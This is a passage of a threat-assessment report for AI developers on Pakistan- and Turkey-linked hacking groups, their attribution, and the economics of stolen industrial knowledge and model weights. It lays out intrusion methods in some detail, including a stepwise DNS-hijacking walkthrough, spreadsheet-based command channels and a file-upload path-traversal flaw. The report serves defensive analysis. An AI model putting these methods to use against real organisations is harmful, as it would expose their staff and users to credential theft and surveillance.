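2. Their server held HackBrowserData, a public tool for stealing browser passwords that Transparent Tribe had used before.
3. It also held GateSentinel, a public remote-control program that Bitdefender had found in the vibeware campaign.
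4. A related backdoor took its orders from Google Sheets in almost the same way as SheetCreep, an earlier piece of malware.

The fourth reason is the strongest, but SheetCreep's own origin is uncertain. According to Sentinel Assam, the security company Zscaler had only medium confidence that SheetCreep might come from a new subgroup of Transparent Tribe or from another Pakistan-linked group working in parallel. "Medium confidence" has no fixed numerical value, but it could mean 70%, for example. If there is a 70% chance that SheetCreep belongs to Transparent Tribe and a 70% chance that the same people made PATCHCORD, the chance that both are true is 49%, assuming the two judgments are independent. The other three reasons add some support, but two depend on public tools, and the GateSentinel link depends on another medium-confidence attribution.

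Press and official accounts mostly kept this uncertainty. Tarre (2026), in *APT36-linked malware cluster targets South Asia telecoms*, repeated Acronis's moderate confidence. Paganini (2026), in *APT36 Suspected in PATCHCORD Espionage Campaign Using Google Sheets C2*, called the group a suspect. ThaiCERT (2026), in *PATCHCORD Backdoor Found Using Google Sheets as C2 in Cyber Espionage Campaign*, said only that the campaign "may be linked" to the group. The campaign's link to Pakistan is firmer than its link to Transparent Tribe, because a sister group would also be Pakistani, so the difference between the two groups hardly matters to a company deciding which states to worry about.

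Transparent Tribe was still attacking its traditional targets that summer, whether or not it was behind PATCHCORD. SC Media's *Transparent Tribe targets India, Afghanistan with new malware in Operation RapidRust* covers a Zscaler report on activity observed mainly between August 20 and September 1, 2026. The Hacker News' *Transparent Tribe Deploys New Rust Backdoor Using Private GitHub Repositories for C2* (2026) describes the targets as government and defense organizations in the two countries.

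### How the hackers manage with limited skill

Ordinary cloud services help the hackers communicate with infected computers unnoticed, which is otherwise hard to do. With SheetCreep, an operator enters an encrypted command in a Google spreadsheet. The backdoor checks the spreadsheet regularly, decrypts the command, runs it and writes the encrypted result back. Someone watching the victim's network would see a connection to Google, which most offices can't block. Other malware in these campaigns used Slack, Discord and GitHub in similar ways. AI models also make it easier to write such malware, because they have learned from the instructions and sample code that these services publish for programmers.

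One weakness of this method is that the backdoor needs a login for the spreadsheet. Acronis found that both SheetCreep and its successor stored it in the program itself, where a researcher could extract it. Defenders can also check which program is making the connection. Browsers normally contact Google, but Schipor and colleagues recommend treating it as a possible sign of an intrusion when an unknown program in a temporary folder does so all day. Bitdefender sells products that monitor programs for this, but defenders can follow the advice without buying one.

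The hackers also don't need to discover flaws in software, since they can still do a lot of damage with public ones at companies that are slow to install fixes. The PATCHCORD server held code for exploiting two flaws that were already public, one in Linux and one in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Seqrite, an Indian security company, had earlier caught SideCopy using a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, according to a text in a Hugging Face dataset, but Seqrite had already issued a warning about that flaw. Neither Bitdefender's report nor Acronis's report on PATCHCORD describes the hackers exploiting any Microsoft flaw in 2026. The disk images in the startup campaign took advantage of how Windows normally handles such files.

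None of these operations needed more than RAND's OC3 level, though, as with APT32, the groups may be capable of more. The three reports describe no zero-day, no tampered software update of the kind APT32 sent through FireAnt, and no theft of a very large amount of data. BackupSpy, one of the vibeware programs, collects files for theft but by default skips any larger than 50 megabytes, so it would not collect the weights of a frontier AI model unless an operator changed the setting.

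### Military intelligence or industrial theft?

The shift from ministries to startups is plausibly a shift toward economic espionage. Aerospace companies and defense contractors own designs that Pakistan's arms industry could use, and security startups own source code that a Pakistani competitor could copy. The tools in the vibeware campaign collected PDFs and spreadsheets wherever they found them, and these could easily include technical specifications or a contractor's prices. One tool also collected compressed archives, which can hold any kind of file.

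The common objection that Transparent Tribe isn't seeking financial gain doesn't rule out industrial IP theft. Hive Pro and Pontiroli both say the group is after intelligence rather than financial gain, which distinguishes it from criminals who steal money or demand ransoms. But a government that stole a radar design for its own manufacturers would not be seeking financial gain in that sense either.

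The case for military and political spying is much stronger because it is based on what the hackers collected. The documents Bitdefender recovered concerned soldiers, diplomats and defense policy. The default lists of file types in the hackers' collection tools included Word documents and photographs but left out the usual formats for engineering drawings and source code. A hacker looking for a company's technology would probably have added them.

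The companies also make sense as sources of information about other people. A startup that works with the police knows whom the police are investigating. A telephone company's call records show who talks to whom. There is less reason to steal its technology, since much of it comes from equipment makers that would sell the same products to Pakistan. The hydroelectric company fits this explanation less well, but a military planner would want to know how an enemy's power supply works.

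Thefts from defense contractors remain difficult to classify. Stealing a missile design would be military intelligence if Pakistan's air force studied the design to learn how to evade the missile, but industrial IP theft if a Pakistani factory used it to build the missile. As with the fictional Norvik's files, the theft itself would look the same either way.

None of these reports identifies a stolen design or trade secret, or a Pakistani company that received one. Even the evidence from Cobalt Kitty was stronger, because APT32's recorded commands showed it trying to take trade secrets. Calling Transparent Tribe's campaigns economic espionage is therefore premature. A company's risk from the group probably depends more on its customers than on its technology. A small firm that analyzes data for the Indian police is at greater risk than a larger one with better products and no government clients.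 An AI developer would become a likelier target if it sold its models to India's armed forces.

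## Campaign reports on Turkey-linked groups

Sea Turtle, which Microsoft calls Marbled Dust, is the best-known hacking group that researchers link to Turkey. Many of its known victims are telephone companies, internet providers and IT firms, most of which it seems to have attacked to reach their customers. The victims' industries alone make Sea Turtle look more like an industrial spy than Transparent Tribe does.

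### How DNS hijacking works

Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find a website's numerical address. Other organizations control most of a company's DNS records. A registrar sells domain names and manages the records for its customers, and a registry runs every name with a particular ending, such as .com or Greece's .gr. Anyone who can change a company's records can send its staff to a fake login page and collect their passwords, a technique called DNS hijacking.

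Suppose that hackers want to read the email of Norvik, the fictional scooter company. If they use the methods that Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research team, described in April 2019, they will proceed roughly as follows:

1. They break into Norvik's registrar by sending an employee a phishing message or exploiting a flaw that the registrar has not fixed.
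2. They change the record that tells other computers which server answers lookups for Norvik's domain. The lookups now go to a server of their own.
3. Their server answers with the address of a machine they control instead of the address of Norvik's mail server.
4. They get an encryption certificate for Norvik's domain from a legitimate issuer. Issuers often check only that the applicant controls the domain, and at this point the hackers do. Employees' browsers therefore show the usual padlock.
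5. An employee types in a password. The hackers' machine records it and passes the employee on to the real mail server, so the employee notices only a short delay.
6. The hackers log in to Norvik's email with the genuine password.

The hackers don't touch Norvik's own systems until the last step, which looks like an ordinary login. The false records stayed in place for a few minutes to a few days. The hackers sometimes set them to expire after one second, probably so that computers would not store the false address and reveal the attack later.

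Once inside a network, the hackers also stole the organization's own certificate and used it to imitate the login page of its VPN, the software that lets staff connect from outside. They typically used each stolen certificate for less than a day.

Talos recommends a registry lock, which requires the registry to confirm any change with the customer through a separate channel. A lock would stop an attacker who had only broken into Norvik's registrar, but it would probably be much less useful against one who controlled the registry. Sea Turtle has broken into registries too.

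### The 2019 campaign

Adamitis and colleagues found that the hackers compromised at least 40 organizations in 13 countries between January 2017 and early 2019. Their main targets were almost all in the Middle East and North Africa, and included foreign ministries, military organizations, intelligence agencies and prominent energy organizations. They also compromised registrars, telephone companies, internet providers, IT firms and one registry, apparently mainly to reach the ministries and agencies.

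One of them was Netnod, a Swedish non-profit that runs internet infrastructure. The hackers changed the DNS records for a Netnod address and used this to collect passwords from administrators of domains ending in .sa, Saudi Arabia's country domain. In March 2019 they targeted Cafax, a small Swedish consulting firm where a consultant managed part of the DNS that Netnod was responsible for. Talos concluded with high confidence that they were trying to get back into Netnod.

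The clearest case of hackers reaching customers through their provider is in Greece. In a follow-up report the same year, Adamitis and Rascagneres found that Sea Turtle had entered ICS-Forth, which runs the .gr registry. In April 2019 the hackers redirected traffic from three Greek government bodies with .gr names, probably using this access. ICS-Forth announced the breach on April 19, but the hackers were still in its network five days later. One of their servers had also looked up Talos's blog and the website of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, presumably because the hackers wanted to see what researchers had learned about them.

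Talos called the hackers highly capable, but the flaws it saw them exploit were all publicly known, and the oldest dated from 2009. Their skill was mostly in understanding which organizations control other organizations' DNS records. Most of the individual intrusions look like RAND's OC3 level. The campaign against Netnod may belong in the lower part of OC4 because it required planning across several organizations, but Talos could observe little of the staff, time or money behind it.

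The count of 40 is probably too low. Adamitis and Rascagneres describe a variant of the attack that they attribute to Sea Turtle with moderate confidence. The hackers set up a separate server for each target, so investigators could not find one victim by tracing the server used against another. In one case from January 2018, the false records lasted only three hours.

### Who first named Turkey

Talos was confident that a state sponsored the hackers but did not name one. The first public accusation against Turkey seems to have been a Reuters story, which appeared in the Saudi newspaper Arab News as *Hackers acting in Turkey’s interests believed to be behind recent cyberattacks* (2020). Two British officials and one American, all anonymous, told Reuters that the attacks looked like a state-backed operation to advance Turkish interests. They gave three reasons:

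1. The victims included governments that matter to Turkey's foreign policy.
2. The attacks resembled earlier ones that had used infrastructure registered from Turkey.
3. Confidential intelligence assessments supported the conclusion.

The first reason is only moderately strong if the victims are governments. Reuters found attacks on Greek and Cypriot government email, Iraq's national security adviser and Albania's state intelligence service, but other countries would also want to read some of that correspondence. The hackers also redirected traffic from a Turkish chapter of the Freemasons. Conservative Turkish media had linked the chapter to Fethullah Gulen, the cleric whom Ankara accused of organizing the 2016 coup attempt. This target is a better clue because few foreign governments would care about it. The chapter said it had no connection to Gulen and had lost no data.

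The resemblance to earlier attacks is weaker evidence, since hackers can register infrastructure in a country to mislead investigators. The intelligence assessments may be the best evidence, but outsiders cannot check them. Turkey's Interior Ministry declined to comment, and a senior Turkish official said only that Turkey was itself often a victim of cyberattacks. The Western officials did not know which people or organizations were responsible, so "state-aligned" is again the safer description.

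The Reuters story did not use the name Sea Turtle, but a week later *Turkey’s Pro-Government Hackers Grow Bolder* (2020), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, noted that a Reuters correspondent had made the connection. The connection fits Talos's list of the hackers' servers, which shows targets in Iraq and Cyprus in late 2018 and early 2019, the same period in which Reuters places the attacks on those two governments.

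Later reports add less support than the same number of independent reports would. PwC's *The Tortoise and The Malwahare* (2023) cites the Reuters story when it calls the group "Türkiye-nexus". The Dutch security company Hunt & Hackett also compared its findings with officials' 2020 statements. Microsoft's judgment is probably more independent because the company has its own telemetry. According to The Hacker News' *Sea Turtle Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2024), Microsoft reported in 2021 that the group collected intelligence on Armenia, Cyprus, Greece, Iraq and Syria to serve strategic Turkish interests. Microsoft's *Russian cyberattacks pose greater risk to governments and other insights* (2021) shows that Turkey was new to the company's reporting on state hackers that year, with far fewer attacks than the leading countries.

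### The Dutch telecoms and Kurdish websites

Researchers published little about Sea Turtle for roughly three years after 2020, but the group was still active and using different methods. PwC found that from 2021 to 2023 it used a simple backdoor for Linux and Unix servers, which PwC named SnappyTCP. The backdoor connects the victim's server to the hackers and lets them run commands on it. Its code is almost identical to code in a public GitHub account, and PwC thought there was a "realistic probability" that the hackers controlled that account.

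In January 2024, Hunt & Hackett reported that the group had spent the previous year attacking telephone companies, media organizations, internet providers, IT companies and Kurdish websites in the Netherlands. Some of the websites were affiliated with the PKK, the Kurdish movement that fought a long insurgency against Turkey, according to SecurityWeek's *Turkish Cyberspies Targeting Netherlands*. Hunt & Hackett concluded that the hackers wanted "personal information on minority groups and potential political dissents", which they could use for surveillance.

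In a 2023 intrusion, the hackers logged in to an account for cPanel, a control panel that many companies use to manage their websites. Hunt & Hackett does not know how they got the password. They installed SnappyTCP and copied an email archive into a folder of the victim's public website. They very probably downloaded it from there like any other file on the site. This was quick and needed no special tool for getting data out, but anyone who guessed the address could also have downloaded the archive.

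Hunt & Hackett's view of the motive is plausible, and PwC's findings support it. The group had also set up web addresses resembling those of a Kurdish news agency, an Arab human rights organization in the Golan Heights and a US government-owned Arabic television channel, which would be more likely to fool activists and journalists than engineers. Press summaries of Hunt & Hackett's report mention no manufacturers among the targets, even though the Netherlands has plenty of industrial technology worth stealing, including that of ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced computer chips.

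Hunt & Hackett did not name the victims, according to The Record's *Turkish ‘Sea Turtle’ hackers target Dutch companies in espionage campaign*, and the accounts do not describe what was in the email archive. An IT company's email could contain customers' personal details, passwords, contracts or source code.

Hunt & Hackett rated the group "moderate in sophistication", well below Talos's description of it in 2019. Its methods had become more ordinary. Cimpanu (2024), in *Turkish APT group Sea Turtle returns*, compared three reports and found that the group had moved away from DNS hijacking toward breaking in and copying data directly. This could mean that the group had lost skilled people, or that stolen passwords and old flaws were enough.

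### The Output Messenger zero-day

Sea Turtle used a more advanced method against Kurdish targets in Iraq from April 2024. Microsoft's *Marbled Dust leverages zero-day in Output Messenger for regional espionage* (2025) reports that the group exploited a zero-day in Output Messenger, a chat program that organizations run on their own servers. Microsoft has high confidence that the targets were associated with the Kurdish military in Iraq.

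Output Messenger lets users upload files to the server, which is supposed to store them in one folder. But the server accepted the file name sent by the user's computer without checking it. On most systems, two dots and a slash in a file name mean "go up one folder". By repeating them, the hackers could save a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The script launched a backdoor disguised as part of Output Messenger.

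The server was a valuable place for a backdoor because all the organization's messages passed through it. Microsoft says an intruder there could read every user's communications and impersonate any user. On at least one victim's computer, the hackers gathered files of various types into a single compressed archive, probably to send to one of their own servers.

Microsoft thinks the zero-day suggests that the group has become more technically sophisticated and that its goals may also have become more urgent. The zero-day is evidence that Sea Turtle can find or obtain an unknown flaw, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same with Windows, a major browser or a cloud provider's systems. The flaw is a directory traversal, one of the oldest and best understood types, and Sea Turtle had exploited a publicly known one in Cisco's security equipment by 2019. Output Messenger is also little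 studied, like the Chinese security product that APT32 apparently exploited.

The hackers also needed a working account to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft does not know how they got one in each case. It suspects they used DNS hijacking or slightly misspelled copies of real web addresses. A careful team at OC3 could have managed all of this. Microsoft has moderate confidence that the group checked whether a target used Output Messenger before choosing this attack, and that preparation is perhaps a better sign of its skill.

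Microsoft's May 2025 report appears to be the latest detailed public account of Sea Turtle. A lack of later reports would be weak evidence that the group has stopped, because it had been using SnappyTCP for more than two years before PwC described it.

### StrongPity and the nationalist hackers

StrongPity, also called Promethium, is another espionage group that some researchers connect to Turkey. It adds spyware to the installers of ordinary programs, such as WinRAR, and offers the altered installers on websites that imitate the real download pages. The program installs and works normally, so the victim has little reason for suspicion. Kaspersky reported in 2016 that many of the victims were in Italy and Belgium. In 2020 Bitdefender described targets in Turkey and Syria and thought the group was especially interested in Kurds.

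That interest would suit the Turkish government, but the case for Turkish sponsorship of StrongPity depends heavily on the group's targets. The case is weaker than the one for Sea Turtle, where officials from two governments also cited intelligence. The Italian and Belgian victims are also harder to explain as Turkish priorities. Tampered installers could easily reach engineers, but the known targets give little reason to think StrongPity is looking for industrial designs.

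Turkish nationalist hackers have attacked economic institutions more openly. FDD cites Greek media reports that Turkish hackers breached the websites of Greece's finance ministry and the Athens Stock Exchange in January 2020, and it describes a 2016 attack on Austria's national bank. According to FDD, such hackers technically operate independently of the government. Unlike spies, who try to avoid detection, they seek attention, and they often act in retaliation for something a foreign government has done.

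### Does any of this count as economic espionage?

The best argument for calling Sea Turtle's campaign economic espionage is that it targeted the energy industry. Talos listed prominent energy organizations among the final targets in its first 2019 report and energy companies in its second. Turkey was then in a dispute with Greece and Cyprus over gas exploration in the eastern Mediterranean, and its officials would have benefited from knowing the companies' drilling plans or their offers to the Cypriot government. But Talos doesn't name the companies or identify any stolen files, and an energy company's email could also interest a spy concerned only with foreign policy.

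PwC wrote that the group was "almost certainly" collecting information to further "some type of economic or political interest", a phrase Cimpanu repeats. The phrase covers nearly every reason a state might have for spying, and PwC's report contains no example of an economic interest. Its detailed explanation is about surveillance, for which telephone companies are useful because they have call records, and IT companies because they have access to their customers' networks.

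The hackers' actions inside the victims' networks do not suggest industrial IP theft, although the victims' industries alone could. At Netnod and ICS-Forth, the hackers used their access to change or redirect other organizations' traffic. In the Dutch case, they took email. Sea Turtle has been in a position to steal technology from IT companies for years, but none of these reports describes it copying a design or a product's source code.

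This evidence has a gap, though, because Talos followed the 2019 campaign largely through DNS records and the hackers' servers, which show whose passwords the hackers were after but not what they read after logging in. Logging in with genuine passwords would also have left few traces for anyone else to find. The lack of reported technology theft is therefore stronger evidence that none occurred in the Dutch intrusion that Hunt & Hackett examined than among the 40 earlier victims. Surveillance and foreign intelligence, which Turkey's G20 commitment does not cover, still explain the targeting far better than technology theft does, because they account for the Kurdish websites, the Freemasons, the ministries and the Iraqi targets together.

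### An AI developer's suppliers

An AI developer depends on the kinds of companies that Sea Turtle breaks into. It has a registrar and an internet provider, and it may rent computing power from a cloud company or pay contractors to maintain its network or host its internal chat. Hackers who took over its DNS records could imitate the page where researchers log in from home.

Physical security keys, which many technology companies issue to staff, would help less than usual against DNS hijacking. A key normally defeats a false login page because it checks the website's name and won't work if the name is wrong. During a hijacking, the name is right and the certificate is valid. The hackers couldn't copy the key, but they could pass its response to the real website and take over that login session. They would still have to reach the model weights and move terabytes of data without anyone noticing.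 The reports on Sea Turtle don't describe it attempting a theft of that size.

A developer also has reason to assess the group's intent separately from its ability. Breaking into a registrar shows that Sea Turtle could probably reach many companies, including some AI developers, but not that anyone in Ankara has asked for a model's weights. Similarly, the group's access to Dutch internet providers does not show that Turkey wanted their business know-how. A report of the group searching an IT company for source code, or targeting researchers whose work had no political value, would be a good reason to reassess its intent.

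For now, an AI developer's users are probably a more attractive target for Sea Turtle than its model weights. Kurdish activists and Turkish exiles presumably use chatbots too, and people tell chatbots about their politics, sources and plans. A service that keeps those conversations has the kind of information the group has looked for at telephone companies.

Talos worried in 2019 that other hackers would copy the group's methods, so a registry lock is worth having even for a developer that thinks Turkey is unlikely to steal from it. The developer can also ask its important suppliers whether they have one.

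## What studies say stolen industrial knowledge is worth to the thief

No public evidence shows what happened to the files that APT32, Transparent Tribe or Sea Turtle stole, so it is unclear from those cases whether industrial theft benefits the thief. The best measurement of the benefit comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a record of what its informants in the West sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used this record to estimate how much the information raised East German productivity.

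### Orders and deliveries in the Stasi's records

Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, so East Germany relied increasingly on spying to get it. State-owned firms told the Stasi, the secret police, what they wanted. In November 1986 the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants partly met the request by delivering manufacturing technology and a chip.

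Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain their method in detail in an earlier version of the paper. The Stasi's database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and some keywords. The economists took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. A report with the keywords "Microelectronics" and "Chemistry" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. They left out about 19% of the reports, which had no keyword they could match. About two-thirds of the rest concerned computers and electronics.

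They then compared the flow of reports with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. In simplified form, with W and E for West and East German productivity in one industry, they estimated this equation:

*change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (reports ÷ East German output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + industry and year effects*

The left side of the equation covers three years, and the reports come from the three years before. The patent gap stands in for the difference in ordinary research. A negative ρ means that spying helped East Germany catch up, and the main 2017 estimate was −0.049. At that rate, an industry that received 1.4 more reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation) reduced West Germany's lead by about 7% over the next three years.

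According to the published version, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War without the spying. The 2017 figures put East German productivity at about 35% of the West German level, so theft accounted for perhaps five of those percentage points. In electronics, the spying only slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. West German productivity in that industry was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The 2017 estimate is that the 1989 gap would have been 562% without espionage.

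### How far to trust the estimate

Some other factor could change both an industry's productivity and the number of reports about it. If West German chemical firms invented more, informants would have more to steal just as the West pulled ahead, and the method would understate the benefit of spying. It would overstate the benefit if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway.

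Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instrumental variables to isolate changes in the flow of reports that the Stasi had not planned. They first used informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities emerged, to predict the flow. They then used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effects were −0.066 and −0.121, both larger than the main estimate.

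Both methods have weaknesses. The Stasi may have placed its 1970 informants in industries that planners already meant to build up. West German counterintelligence may also have caught more informants in industries that were about to advance quickly, which would exaggerate the effect, though the two economists found no sign of this. They had only 16 industries to compare, and counting reports gives a chip design the same weight as a trade brochure.

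The researchers also tested whether the same reports predicted changes in West Germany's lead over 18 other developed countries, which never received the information. Only Luxembourg showed a statistically significant effect, and it went in the opposite direction, which supports the earlier results. The evidence that theft helped East Germany is therefore good, but the size of the benefit is much less certain, since the 2017 estimate is only about 6% when expressed in the same way as the published 13.3%.

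East German industries that received more stolen information also went on to file fewer patents of their own. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the program failed overall, because its secrecy clashed with the openness science needs and it diverted resources from East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson's results support her claim about lost research but not about overall failure. In their 2017 simulation, the loss of patents cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain. The damage could have grown after 1989 if East Germany had survived, since a country that stops training inventors may not see the effects for years.

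### Absorptive capacity and a stolen engine

Most of the reports were probably of little use. The Stasi graded many of them, and called only 2.8% of those "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity. The results for the other grades are noisy, since low-graded reports seemed to help more than those graded "valuable".

The reports also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West in productivity. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the estimated effect was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was not statistically significant. The likely reason is that industries closer to the West were better able to use outside knowledge, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

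Suppose a motorcycle maker obtains the complete drawings for a modern car engine. The drawings give the shape, material and tolerance of every part. To make the parts, the company also needs molds for the engine block and machines that can grind its cylinders precisely enough. It needs suppliers for the piston rings and fuel injectors, and they may refuse the work if they recognize the design as another company's. Its first engines will probably burn oil or overheat. An engineer who has built similar engines might recognize that the block cooled too fast in its mold, while a beginner could spend months looking for the fault in the drawings.

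The drawings could save years of work for a company that has the tooling, suppliers and engineers to use them, but other companies would gain very little. Hackers can also take machine settings and test results, which supply some of what drawings leave out. The fictional Norvik, for example, kept the settings of its welding machines on the same server as its battery designs. But a thief can't ask the designers questions, as a licensee such as VinFast can.

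### The argument that complex weapons are too hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that this problem has become much worse as technology has grown more complex. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to American standards. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money, contrary to the theory of an "advantage of backwardness", in which poorer countries catch up cheaply by using what richer ones have already discovered.

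Much of their case rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and can't easily put in a document. In War on the Rocks, they quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Jet engines are a good example. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A copied engine that works 99% of the time might be good enough for a scooter, but it would be useless in such a plane.

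A critic replied in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many important military technologies, such as cruise missiles, are considerably easier to master. This seems right, and it limits the argument to the most complex systems. The argument's evidence on fighters also describes China in 2019, and a country can acquire tacit knowledge if it practices for long enough.

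The two studies conflict on whether stolen information helps a country that is behind. East German factories gained from 20 years of imitation, even in an industry as complex as electronics, which suggests that imitation saved them time or money. Gilli and Gilli could answer that technology was simpler in the 1980s. They could also point to the Soviet Union, which often reached technical dead ends with what it stole, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

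The two studies mostly address different questions. Glitz and Meyersson measured whether theft made ordinary industries more productive than they would have been without it, while Gilli and Gilli asked whether it lets a country match the world's best weapons. A factory can profit from a modest improvement even if it remains far behind its rivals, but an air force may gain little from a fighter that is slightly better but still inferior. East German electronics fits both accounts, since theft helped the industry but it still fell further behind.

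### Studies of more recent theft

The East German informants worked inside Western organizations, many of them as engineers, and some could presumably explain what they sent, whereas hackers usually have only the files. There is also much less evidence on what hackers' thefts are worth. *William Akoto and Trey Herr, Buried in the Ground* (2026), American University's summary of a paper on economic espionage by computer, emphasizes how hard it is to measure even the victims' losses, which include damaged reputations and disrupted work as well as money. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* found that only American and European authorities had published assessments of the problem, and that all of these were already more than five years old.

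*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against American industry, about 79% of which investigators attributed to China. When the thief succeeded, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, compared with other firms in its industry. Kao and Tadepalli found no such decline in the 38 cases where the thief failed. However, companies with weak management might be both easier to rob and more likely to shrink even without a theft.

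The thief's gain was harder to find. American exports in the affected sectors fell by about 40% over a decade, but China's did not rise to replace them. China may still have benefited if its firms used the stolen technology to replace imports, which export figures would not show. The 40% estimate is also unsettled, since an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026), put the decline at 60%. Either figure seems very large for thefts that usually affected one company at a time.

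These estimates combine hacking with theft by employees and cover only cases that became public, so they are better evidence that theft can hurt a victim than that hacking benefits a government. *Who spies on whom* (Akoto, 2024) provides indirect evidence of what the thief gains. It found that state-sponsored economic cyber espionage is common between countries with similar products and manufacturing. One possible reason is that a country that already makes engines, for example, can use a stolen engine design. Another is that such countries compete for the same customers.

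### What a thief could do with model weights

A file of model weights is more like a finished engine than a set of drawings, and the thief can copy it for almost nothing. Someone with the weights doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, just as the buyer of an engine doesn't need to know how the factory cast the block. Developers have already applied much of their tacit knowledge by the time training ends. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies only weakly to a thief who only wants to use the model as it is.

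The thief does need chips to run a stolen model. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about thirteen Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, before it processed any text. An intelligence agency could sort intercepted messages with a modest number of these chips. A company offering a chatbot to millions of people would need far more, along with engineers who can keep them running efficiently. If the thief took only the weights, the engineers might also have to rebuild the software that runs the model. People who have worked with large open models, which anyone can download, could probably do this.

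Improving the model is harder. With some additional training, a competent team could adapt it to the thief's language or to a particular job, and could use its answers to train smaller models. But the weights don't include the training data or the developer's reasons for choosing one method over another, and building a successor takes far more computing power than running the original. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies almost fully here. If the thief lacked a strong AI industry, the stolen model would gradually become outdated.

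How long stolen model weights stay valuable depends on the alternatives. The thief could have legally downloaded the best open model and run it in private, so the stolen weights are worth only what they add to that. Open models have generally trailed the best closed ones. If the lag is twelve months and the thief needs four months to get the stolen model working, the theft gives eight months of advantage. If the lag shrinks to six months, it gives two. By contrast, a carmaker might use an engine design for a decade. This reasoning fits Kao and Tadepalli's finding that victims in industries with high research spending lost less revenue, perhaps because their technology was going out of date anyway.

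A short advantage can still be worth a lot to a government. For example, it could do serious damage in eight months with a stolen model that is much better than any open one at finding software flaws, and the developer could not monitor its use or cut off access. A business selling the same model would have less time to recover its costs and would risk exposing the theft.

Glitz and Meyersson's finding that theft can benefit the thief also applies to running a stolen AI model, probably more strongly than to industrial designs, because one file contains so much of the value. Their finding about who benefits most applies less well, because East Germany gained most where it was already close to the West, while a country with a leading model of its own would gain little from running someone else's. A country with plenty of chips and engineers but no comparable model would gain the most. It would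 have to keep stealing to stay close to the leaders, as East Germany did in electronics, so every important new model would give it another reason to steal.

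## Comparisons of national hacking programs and the other candidate states

Researchers have identified hacking groups linked to Turkey and Pakistan, so both countries are candidates for an AI developer's list of mid-tier attackers. Published comparisons of national cyber power cover many states at once and could suggest other candidates, but most measure something much broader than the ability to break into a company.

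### Tiers and rankings

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organization, writes a separate assessment of each state. The first volume, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), covers 15 states in seven categories. Only two, intelligence and offensive capability, directly concern breaking into foreign networks. The others are strategy, governance, dependence on digital technology, resilience, and leadership in international debates.

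IISS then sorts the states into three tiers, with the United States alone in the first. The Algemeiner's *Israel Ranks Among Strongest Global Cyber Powers* (2021) places Israel in the second tier with China, Russia and Britain, above Iran and North Korea. TRT World reported that India and Vietnam are in the third. North Korea and Iran therefore share a tier with India, although companies have far more reason to fear North Korean hackers than Indian ones.

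A second volume in 2023 covered ten more states. *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's summary of the findings, reports that Turkey has high aspirations but does not lead the world in any of the seven categories, mainly because of problems in domestic governance. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia use hacking for intelligence, especially surveillance, but "have yet to fulfil their potential". Both are rich enough to buy what they lack. Neither volume covers Pakistan or South Korea.

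OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* objects that IISS relied mostly on public information and intuitive analysis. Such judgments also become outdated. The Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines*, written after the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, describes the Saudi and Emirati programs as mature and already using offensive tools. Shafaq News' *Middle East cyber war* attributes to IISS a newer ranking, from 2025, that places Israel first in the Middle East for offensive capacity, followed by Iran, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The two volumes use tiers rather than a numbered ranking, so this claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

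Harvard's Belfer Center uses numbers instead. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, ranked 30 states on eight objectives that a government might pursue by computer. The objectives include foreign intelligence and destroying an enemy's infrastructure, but also defending the country's own networks and helping to write international technical standards. For each objective, the index multiplies two scores:

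*score for an objective = average capability (0 to 100) × intent (0 to 1)*

The overall score is the sum of the scores for the eight objectives. Capability scores are based on 29 indicators, such as the number of military cyber staff. Intent scores are based on national strategies, official statements and known attacks.

Vietnam's result shows how this can mislead. It rose from 20th in 2020 to 8th in 2022, ahead of France, entirely because its intent score increased, while its capability stayed steady. For example, a state that scores 40 for capability and 0.4 for intent on an objective gets 16. If its intent score doubles to 0.8, it gets 32, even though its capability hasn't changed.

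A state can also raise its intent score without hacking anyone. Voo and colleagues list ten indicators of intent to build up a country's commercial technology, the objective that includes industrial espionage. Only one covers whether the state has carried out an attack. The others cover, for example, whether it funds cyber research, has a workforce training plan, or sits on international standards committees.

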